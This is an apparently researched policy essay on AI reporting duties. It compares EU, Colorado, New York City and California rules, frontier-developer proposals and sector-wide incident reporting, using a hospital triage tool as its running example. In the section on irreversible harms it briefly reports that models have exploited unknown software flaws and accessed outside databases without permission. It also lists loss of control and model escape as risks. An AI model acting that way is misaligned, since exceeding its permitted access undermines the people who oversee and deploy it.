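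The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. A system for a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and still register the system. Local Law 144 requires no such record when an employer decides that the law does not cover its tool.

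### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. The 2024 Colorado AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to tell the state's Attorney General when they discovered that a system had caused discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*.

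Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public services. A Taiwanese news article, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, describes the main duties. Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the system for such a decision.

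If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct inaccurate data and request a meaningful review by a human. If the law covers the bank's system, the applicant with the misread payslip can learn that software was involved, correct the income figure and have someone reconsider the loan. But the information goes to her, and the state may never hear about it. If the same fault affected 1,000 applicants, each could receive a separate explanation without anyone noticing the pattern.

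Individuals cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the Attorney General. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation before facing action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The law's reach depends on its "material influence" test, which covers ranking, scoring or recommending people if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision. This test is much broader than New York City's and would probably cover the employer that gives its software a weight of 30 percent. The law excludes some common tools, including calculators, databases and certain language tools.

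In October the Attorney General's office published draft rules that presume material influence in some circumstances. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

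Enforcement is in some doubt. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the old act in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. But the suit challenged the act that the state has since repealed, and both Crenshaw in October and Zweifel-Keegan in late November treated 1 January as the starting date.

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions begin on the same day. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, mostly those with large revenues or data on many people. A small employer could therefore have duties in Colorado but none under the California rules.

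### Small models, missing records and self-classification

The table compares what each duty would tell an authority or the public about AI.

| Setting | Trigger | Who receives the information | Public? | Shows AI's role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Possible link to serious harm, or a dangerous malfunction | FDA | Mostly | Not as standard |
| Vehicles, US | Crash with automation in use within 30 seconds | NHTSA | Yes, with some details withheld | Shows use, not fault |
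| Banks, US | Examiner's request | Bank supervisor | No | If the examiner asks |
| Insurers, US | Regulator's request; yearly filing for some in Colorado | State regulator | Generally no | Yes |
| Hiring, New York City | Tool outweighs other criteria | Candidates and the public | If the employer posts it | Yes |
| High-risk systems, EU (from December 2027) | Listed use or regulated product; serious incident | EU database; national authorities | Most registrations | Yes |
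| Important decisions, Colorado (from January 2027) | Technology materially influences the decision | The person affected | No | Yes |

None of these triggers depends on training compute. Even a formula trained on a laptop in a few seconds can require a bias audit in New York or an explanation in Colorado.

But these duties do not produce a single record of AI in use. NHTSA can count crashes, while the FDA can count injuries but cannot tell how many involved AI. A bank examiner may know a lot about one bank's models but be unable to publish any of it. If one faulty language model misread documents for a bank, an insurer and an employer, each might answer to a different authority or to none, and nobody would be responsible for connecting the cases.

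The duties also differ in how much they leave to the organisation's own judgment. Carmakers have little room to dispute what counts as a crash or whether the 30-second rule applies, but whether a score "outweighs" an interview depends on how a manager describes the decision. Public bodies have this latitude too. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

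## The case for covering only the largest developers

Many people who want rules for frontier models would put new duties on only a handful of companies and leave the use of AI in banks and hospitals to their existing regulators. They argue that the most capable models will be the first to create the gravest dangers, and that the few firms able to build such models know things about them that nobody else does. They add that paperwork burdens small firms most, that an agency can examine only so many companies, and that a narrow law can pass now and provide evidence for later ones.

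California's legislature adopted much of this reasoning in SB 53. It wrote in the bill's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, that it wants the public to learn of serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The most detailed recent version is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It would cover a developer only if the developer had trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The few covered companies would have heavy duties. The government would set minimum safety standards and send examiners to check compliance. In an emergency, it could order a company to stop developing or using a model, but the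 order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) focuses on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and the automation of AI research where it could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier systems could plausibly enable it soon.

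The most important of these reasons is that the harm could be irreversible. A bank that wrongly refuses 1,000 mortgages can reconsider the applications, and a regulator can learn from the early cases, but a report filed after an epidemic would not undo it. The government therefore needs to know about a model's dangerous ability before anyone uses it, when the developer may be the only organisation that knows.

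Some of these dangers have already appeared. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

Supporters disagree about which dangers belong on the list. ARI adds chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations by foreign states. Manipulation fits the argument less well than the others, because a cheap model can probably write passable propaganda. A longer list makes it harder to argue that only frontier developers need to report.

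The main objection is that dangerous abilities spread. Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years. Many more developers could then produce it without having to report under a fixed threshold of 10^26.

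Defenders of narrow duties can reply that once the first model with a dangerous ability appears, governments can expect others to follow. If a large laboratory reports that its model can help a novice make a pathogen, the government has some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. ARI would also have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. These are good reasons to start with the largest developers, but a warning about one company's model does not make the next company test its own. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models but does not require them to.

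### What only the developers know

A hospital can see what a model writes in a patient's notes, but not what the model did in tests before release, how well the developer protects the weights, or how the developer uses a more capable unreleased model. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature considered voluntary disclosure of such matters to have been too inconsistent to protect the public.

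ARI's proposal on automated AI research shows how specialised this information can be. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could accelerate sharply or stall. The companies hold the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. ARI would require them to file confidential reports every quarter and within four business days of a major change. It modelled both requirements on the reports that listed American companies send to the securities regulator.

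The filings would rely on figures that an examiner could audit, such as the share of a company's computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of the AI's work that a person examines. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week and employees examined 500 of them, the second figure would be 5 percent. A regulator could see whether that figure was falling as the agents did more. A bank or hospital would have no comparable figures to report.

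But the company with the information also decides how to present it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether transparency reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate. Reason Foundation fears that officials could lose important findings in the "bureaucratic sludge" of California's quarterly summaries of internal risk, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed.

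ARI proposes that officials check the reports. A permanent oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine whether each developer followed its published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. A company could pass the first check and fail the second by faithfully carrying out a weak plan.

### Compliance costs and small firms

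Some of the cost of a reporting duty is the same for every company, because each one has to read the law, set up a way to record incidents, write the framework and deal with the regulator. If this work costs $3 million a year, it takes up 15 percent of a start-up's $20 million budget but 0.03 percent of a large laboratory's $10 billion budget.

The cost of complying depends on the duty. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The extra cost for such companies is small, but a start-up would have to create those practices from scratch. Anthropic supported the exemptions for smaller firms because it considered them less likely to develop powerful models.

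Exempt companies may still have to produce paperwork similar to what the law requires. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors expect customers and backers to demand it, although others see good governance as a sign that a start-up is ready to grow.

An obvious objection is that a small firm can also cause a large disaster. Supporters usually reply that a small firm cannot afford to train a model that dangerous, but this argument has weakened as training has become cheaper. A legislature can also scale the duties to the size of the firm, as California did when it gave frontier developers with less revenue fewer duties.

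### The October 2026 dispute over a threshold of 10^25

The argument about small firms intensified over a draft federal bill from Anthropic. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing the bill to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

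The draft counted models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized that figure. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

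He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he called the threshold about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations. The largest run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate used about 5 × 10^26, which would make the gap 50-fold. Sacks also said that rich laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than small ones and might gain an advantage as a result.

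Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics of the draft, mostly those who thought it too weak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and was shared with a small number of congressional offices. He promised to revise the language on overriding state laws. He defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people as California's, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

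Anthropic's June framework contains a more direct answer to Sacks. It would cover developers above 10^25 operations only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the bill includes this condition, it will exempt almost every start-up.

Sacks has a stronger case without the condition. If we allow for cheaper chips, Clark's cost estimate for a training run at 10^25 operations falls to about $3.5 million. Plenty of start-ups could afford that. "Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, since many start-ups pay for access to other companies' models and never train a large one.

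The following comparison applies four tests to three hypothetical companies. All their revenue comes from AI.

| | Small start-up | Well-funded start-up | Established AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Annual revenue | $80 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Annual spending on training | $40 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| All AI research spending, including training | $100 million | $500 million | $800 million |
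| SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| ARI's blueprint | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^25 operations alone | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold than ARI's, yet it exempts a start-up that ARI's would cover. ARI's version would be harder on a young company that spends heavily before it has any customers, as many AI start-ups do. The compute threshold alone therefore does not show whether a law burdens small firms, and the second condition matters more if the worry is fixed costs.

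Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Sacks and the safety advocates could both have been right, because a law can apply to many companies and still require little of them.

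### The limits of an agency's attention

ARI expects the government to have enough expertise to examine frontier developers but probably not enough staff to examine all of them continuously. Its blueprint lists five areas of risk, and each needs a check on compliance and another on adequacy, so each company would need ten assessments per cycle. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Eight companies would need 80 assessments per cycle, and 30 would need 300. If the agency covered 30 companies with the same staff, it would have about a quarter as much time for each assessment.

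If a legislature gave the agency more money, the agency might be able to hire many more clerks but only a few more specialists who can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons. Those specialists are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

ARI's blueprint would allow private examiners if a competent market for them develops. At first, the government would do all the work. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited private examiner for each area of risk. In the final phase, a second private examiner, assigned by the government, would take over much of the government's share of the work. Officials would always do some examinations themselves and would never delegate the judgment of whether a safety framework is adequate.

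Private examiners pose their own problem because companies prefer lenient ones. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised Anthropic's draft on this ground, predicting that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. ARI would route the fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an examiner's revenue that could come from one developer, and rotate the staff. Anthropic's June framework also warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. These safeguards would reduce the pressure to be lenient, but the agency would have to supervise the examiners as well as the developers.

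The capacity argument is strongest for this kind of close examination. A short incident report takes far less time to review, and an agency can sort thousands of them by type and severity before anyone reads one in full. An office too small to examine 1,000 companies closely could still notice that 200 reports involved the same product.

### A law that can pass

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. Reason Foundation calls SB 53 a "better first step" than the vetoed bill because it relies on disclosure instead of technical requirements, and so lets legislators base rules on demonstrated risks.

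Congress has found it harder to agree. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their draft covered frontier safety, and they probably would not have agreed sooner on a bill that also covered every hospital and employer.

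State laws can also become a model for federal ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint from June that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Under SB 53, California can let developers comply with a federal incident reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

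One objection is that a law meant as a first step may never be followed by a stronger one. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would then have needed another act of Congress, which the companies covered by the first law would have had strong reason to resist.

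ARI's blueprint deals with this in two ways. Compliance with the federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and states could add stricter rules. The scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry would force a review, but it would let opponents end the scheme by doing nothing.

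Supporters differ most over how long the law should stay narrow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", but the further work they call for, such as preparing for AI systems that improve themselves, still concerns frontier models. In 2025, Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold an "acceptable starting point" but said it might miss some powerful models. Reason Foundation wants the definition to keep up with technology, but says legislators may reach for "heavier tools" if disclosure fails. ARI treats the small number of companies covered as part of the design and would require more of them.

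A "first step" can mean a step towards stricter rules for the same companies or towards rules that cover more companies. In its first year, SB 53 has mostly led to proposals for stricter rules on frontier developers, such as California's AB 1.

A narrow law can generate evidence for later ones, but only about the kinds of systems it covers. Legislators may learn a lot about how to regulate the next model from tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, but those tests don't measure how often loan software misreads a payslip. Waiting for more frontier reports, however good they are, won't give a legislature the evidence it needs to decide whether banks should report.

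### Ordinary harms and existing law

Supporters of this approach usually argue that other laws deal with ordinary harms. Lending and discrimination law covers a refused mortgage, product safety law covers a faulty scanner, and consumer protection law covers a misleading chatbot. These laws apply whether a person, a formula or a language model made the mistake. A special duty for AI might give a bank one set of rules for a bad decision by software and another for the same decision by an employee.

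Some supporters of narrow duties design their proposals to leave room for other laws, though they seldom argue for this at length. ARI's blueprint would leave state laws outside its scope untouched, and complying with the federal rules would not give a frontier developer immunity under those laws. Anthropic's June framework likewise would not displace claims under other state laws. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies instead of models but accept that rules about particular uses still have some role.

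Existing law can help only if someone discovers the harm, and sectors differ greatly in what they record. This weakens the case for relying on existing law but doesn't refute it, since a legislature could improve the records in each sector without changing the frontier laws.

The reasons for limiting frontier duties to a few developers depend on what those developers report, so they don't rule out reporting on other AI. Developers are asked to report on a model's ability to help with weapons because they have that information. By the same reasoning, hospitals and their software suppliers would report wrong drugs in patients' notes. A small clinic may lack the resources to write a 100-page safety framework, but it could fill in a one-page form.

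The two kinds of duty can also coexist. Under ARI's blueprint, once the federal law took effect, a state could still require lenders to report errors made by their software, and this would not change any frontier developer's duties.

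## The case for reporting duties across whole sectors

A sector-wide reporting duty applies to every organisation that supplies or uses AI for a given purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan or how soon a patient sees a doctor. The size of the model does not matter. The argument for such duties has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from AI arises where people use it.
2. The regulators, developers and other users who could act on that harm do not see it now.
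3. Reports would let them see it and correct it.
4. The benefit is worth the cost.

The claims about where harm arises and who sees it are well supported. The design of the duty strongly affects whether reports lead to corrections and how much burden reporting imposes.

### Who makes the argument

The idea has official backing in the United States. In November 2023, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advised the president, recommended monitoring emerging risks through adverse event reporting (*NAIAC Document Archive*, 2025).

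Researchers at Stanford University have worked out the proposal in more detail. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often appear only after release, and that private companies hold most of the information about them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a longer paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 existing reporting systems and then proposes a design. Bommasani and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their chapter on adverse events. These sources are not fully independent, because the brief and the longer paper share three authors, and some of the people behind the California report also wrote the national committee's recommendation.

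Most of these researchers do not propose requiring every hospital or bank to report. Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report and inviting users to do so voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, also combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, but would require reports from "relevant AI actors", which could include organisations that only use AI.

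Two bills in Congress would directly bind companies that use AI for important decisions. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a House version in September. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) presented the bill as a response to bias in automated decisions about housing, jobs and credit. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, which endorsed the bill, spoke of a "vast information imbalance" between individuals and the organisations that use AI. The second bill was introduced in December 2025. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, it would require evaluations before use and yearly assessments.

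Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* lists no action on Wyden's bill after its referral to committee on the day he introduced it. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends.

Some organisations want both narrow frontier rules and wider incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation would confine the new frontier duties it proposes to a few companies, but its *Policy Recommendations* also ask Congress to support a voluntary hub for reporting incidents ranging from stolen models to illegal discrimination. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar hub.

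### Where harm arises and who sees it

Some faults appear in use, such as a wrong drug in a patient's notes or a misread payslip. The developer's tests may miss them, because other firms often change the model before anyone relies on it. Gailmard and colleagues point out that a firm adapting a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features or make it perform worse.

The case for sector-wide reporting doesn't depend on showing that ordinary uses of AI cause most of the harm, or the worst of it. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics can accept that these uses also hurt people.

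People seldom report these faults to anyone beyond the business they dealt with. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. They told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency only 10 percent. If people treat AI in the same way, the bank will hear about the misread payslip and its software supplier may too, but the regulator probably won't.

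Public databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news reports, while the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from volunteers. The news may cover a death linked to a chatbot but miss a thousand wrongly refused mortgages, unless someone first discovers that the same software caused them.

Several people may also need to pool what they know about one event. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency room in which staff reports most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped too.

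### One hospital's triage tool

The three main designs for a sector-wide reporting duty are a register of systems in use, a report when harm occurs, and an assessment filed before use.

The hospital's emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year and uses software to sort them by urgency. The software reads a nurse's notes and the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure, then assigns a level from 1 to 5. In March the supplier updates it. The old version underestimated the urgency of 10 percent of patients having a heart attack without chest pain, and the new version does so for 30 percent. The hospital sees 100 such patients a year, so these errors rise from 10 a year to 30, and three patients a year now suffer serious harm while they wait.

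Two hundred hospitals of the same size use the product, and all have the same problem.

### A register of systems in use

A register lists the AI systems that organisations use, with their purposes and usually their suppliers. Wyden's bill would create a public one, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC would update it every quarter, and anyone could search it by company or type of decision. Entries would include the sources of the system's data where possible, the kinds of measure the company uses to judge performance, and a link to instructions for contesting a decision.

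A register can also show how much an organisation uses a system. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High Risk AI* (2024) proposed public statistics on police use. For image searches, these would include the type of offence, the source of the image and the searcher's role, such as detective or laboratory technician. For gunshot detectors, they would include the area where the sensors are.

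With a register, a health regulator could find all 200 hospitals that use the triage tool. If one hospital discovered the fault, the regulator could warn the other 199 the same day. But the regulator could not detect the fault from the register, because the software's entry would look the same before and after patients came to harm. Unless hospitals had to record updates, the regulator also could not tell which of them had installed the March version.

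Exemptions can leave large gaps in reporting. In February 2024 the national committee recommended limiting the federal AI inventory's exemption for common commercial products. A similar exemption for hospitals could leave general-purpose chat tools unreported, even though staff may use them for clinical work that nobody had in mind when the hospital bought them.

### A report when harm occurs

Incident reports start from an injury or a mistake. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a form for such reports that any country or sector could use. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

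- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Perset and colleagues began with 88 items of information from four existing frameworks and kept 29 for their reporting form, seven of them mandatory. Governments could use the form for compulsory or voluntary reports.

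The injured heart patients would count under this definition because it includes indirect harm, even though the software only ranked them and a nurse could have overruled it.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same software, and staff at each see three serious injuries a year, which they may blame on a busy night. If they suspect the software in a third of cases, and the hospitals report half of those, officials would hear about 100 of the 600 injuries. Because those 100 reports would all involve one product and one kind of patient, an official could still see a pattern that no single hospital could.

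This example partly answers the common objection that people under-report even when the law requires reports. Low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, supports that objection. An incomplete record can still expose a fault, but it cannot show how common the fault is.

A regulator also needs to know how much people use a product to judge how common a fault is. If it receives 40 reports about a rival triage tool, for example, it needs to know that only 20 hospitals use that tool. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such usage figures as an unsolved problem in their proposal.

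| | First tool | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 200 | 20 |
| Patient visits a year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reports | 100 | 40 |
| Reports per 100,000 visits | 1 | 4 |

The first tool has more reports than the second, but only a quarter as many per patient visit. Calculating these rates requires the number of patient visits, so a register that recorded them would be a good complement to incident reports. The rates could still mislead if one tool's users reported more carefully than the other's.

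Reporting also depends on how easy the event is to recognise. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A bird strike often leaves a dent or feathers, but when software assigns the wrong urgency level, the record looks normal. A legal duty alone is therefore unlikely to produce a similar reporting rate for these software errors.

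### Trivial reports and narrow criteria

A system can also receive too many reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If every hospital had to report every AI error, officials might miss the serious cases among the harmless ones.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and reviewing the reports often to decide whether to widen the set. Gailmard and colleagues would start with severe incidents, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. They acknowledge that this could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, and add that existing risks such as bias remain important.

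A narrow first list of reportable incidents would probably leave out a wrongly refused mortgage, which is a drawback for anyone who wants sector-wide duties because of ordinary harms. But a narrow list could still cover ordinary errors that affect many people. A bank regulator, for example, could require a report whenever a software error had changed the outcome for more than 50 applicants, which would exclude isolated mistakes.

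Combining mandatory reports with a voluntary channel also helps, because the channel could collect near misses without making every hospital document each one. If a nurse notices that the triage tool has ranked a patient too low and calls a doctor in time, nobody is hurt, but regulators can learn as much about the fault as they would from an injury. Wei and Heim find broad agreement among researchers that regulators should not punish people who report their own near misses.

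Under the mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting that Bommasani and colleagues suggest, the triage tool's developer would have to report, while the hospital could choose whether to. But the developer cannot report an injury that no hospital has told it about. Supporters of a true sector-wide duty would therefore require the hospital to report too, as American device law already does for deaths and serious injuries.

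### Evidence that reports lead to corrections

Some of the best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have taken more care because they knew they would have to report. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

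These laws cover ordinary businesses as well as specialists, so they are a useful precedent for reporting duties on banks and employers. However, an AI reporting law could have a smaller effect, because a biased score is much harder to recognise than a stolen database.

Elsewhere, the results of reporting depend on what happens afterwards. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites research finding that incident reporting in healthcare works best when linked to standard corrective actions. Transport accident boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Collecting reports may therefore achieve little if no one has the authority, money or plan to act on them. For the triage tool, a plan could simply require the supplier to retest the software and the regulator to alert every hospital on the register after five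 similar reports in a month.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Supporters of incident reporting often cite aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, and because NASA does not regulate airlines, workers have less reason to fear reporting to it. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that were not known from any other source.

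This success supports voluntary, confidential reports but not mandatory ones, which airlines must file separately for certain accidents. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of a fine discourages honest accounts. A health regulator might therefore need a confidential channel for the nurse who typed the wrong symptom into the triage tool and a compulsory one for the hospital whose patient was seriously harmed.

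Even another transport industry struggled to copy the aviation system. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective.

AI developers may be harder to persuade than railways. Wei and Heim note that developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries at once, so far more organisations would have to take part. And a regulator that worked as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might start to put the companies' interests first.

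Hospitals resemble aviation more than AI developers do. Hospital staff already report safety incidents, belong to licensed professions and usually want the same result as the regulator. Lenders and employers are a worse match, because a bank loses little when its software wrongly refuses an applicant, whereas a pilot shares the passengers' danger. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting works best for risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce.

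Fear of lawsuits makes the problem worse. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, warns that incident reports could lead to litigation and prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replies that a company that took part and learned from the reports would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. Her point holds for a company that fixed the fault, but a record showing that the company reported the fault and did nothing would help the person suing it.

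Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding organisations from punishment if they report promptly and openly and have not acted with wilful negligence or misconduct. Legislators would have to decide whether the protection covers only government fines or also lawsuits by injured people. Blocking lawsuits might make organisations report more frankly, but the heart patients would lose their claim to compensation.

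### An assessment filed before use

An assessment is meant to find faults before anyone is hurt. Under Wyden's bill, a covered company would have to study a system's likely effects and send the FTC a summary before deploying the system, then another each year. The company would describe how well the system performs in tests and in practice, and whether it works worse for people of a particular race, sex or age, or with a particular disability. It would also study the process the system replaces. This matters for the triage tool, which should be judged by whether patients fare better than they did when nurses sorted them without software.

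The bill requires only the summary to go to the FTC, so the full assessment could stay private.

Before using the triage tool, the hospital might test it on the records of 5,000 past visits. That would expose a broad failure, such as a tendency to rank older patients too low. But only about ten of those visits would involve a heart attack without chest pain. The old version would misjudge about one of them and the new version about three, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The supplier also released its update after the hospital had filed the assessment. The bill calls for continued testing, but the FTC might not learn of the change until the next yearly summary.

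Companies also have more control over an assessment than over an incident report. They choose the tests for an assessment and describe the results, while an injury triggers an incident report whether or not the company foresaw it. Gailmard and colleagues count this as an advantage of event-based reports.

The bill would leave out many organisations. According to Legisletter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, an unofficial guide, the bill's size tests are $50 million in receipts, $250 million in equity or data on more than one million people. The bill also relies on the FTC's existing jurisdiction, which generally excludes banks and nonprofit organisations. Most American hospitals are nonprofit or public. The bill therefore might not cover the bank that misread the payslip or many emergency departments, although it might cover the companies that sell them software.

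It would also be slow. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

### Defining AI and avoiding duplicate reports

A law that covers small models needs some way to separate AI from other software, and Gailmard and colleagues note that AI has no universally accepted definition. Wyden's bill largely avoids the question by covering any system, software or process that uses computation to produce a result that "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". This would include a logistic regression like Epic's first sepsis model. It could also include a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts, which few people would call AI.

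Incident reports can use a simpler test. The form could include a question about whether any software had scored, ranked or recommended something before the event. The hospital would not have to decide whether the triage tool was AI or had caused the injury, just as carmakers do not have to decide whether automation caused a crash. Officials could then classify the borderline products themselves.

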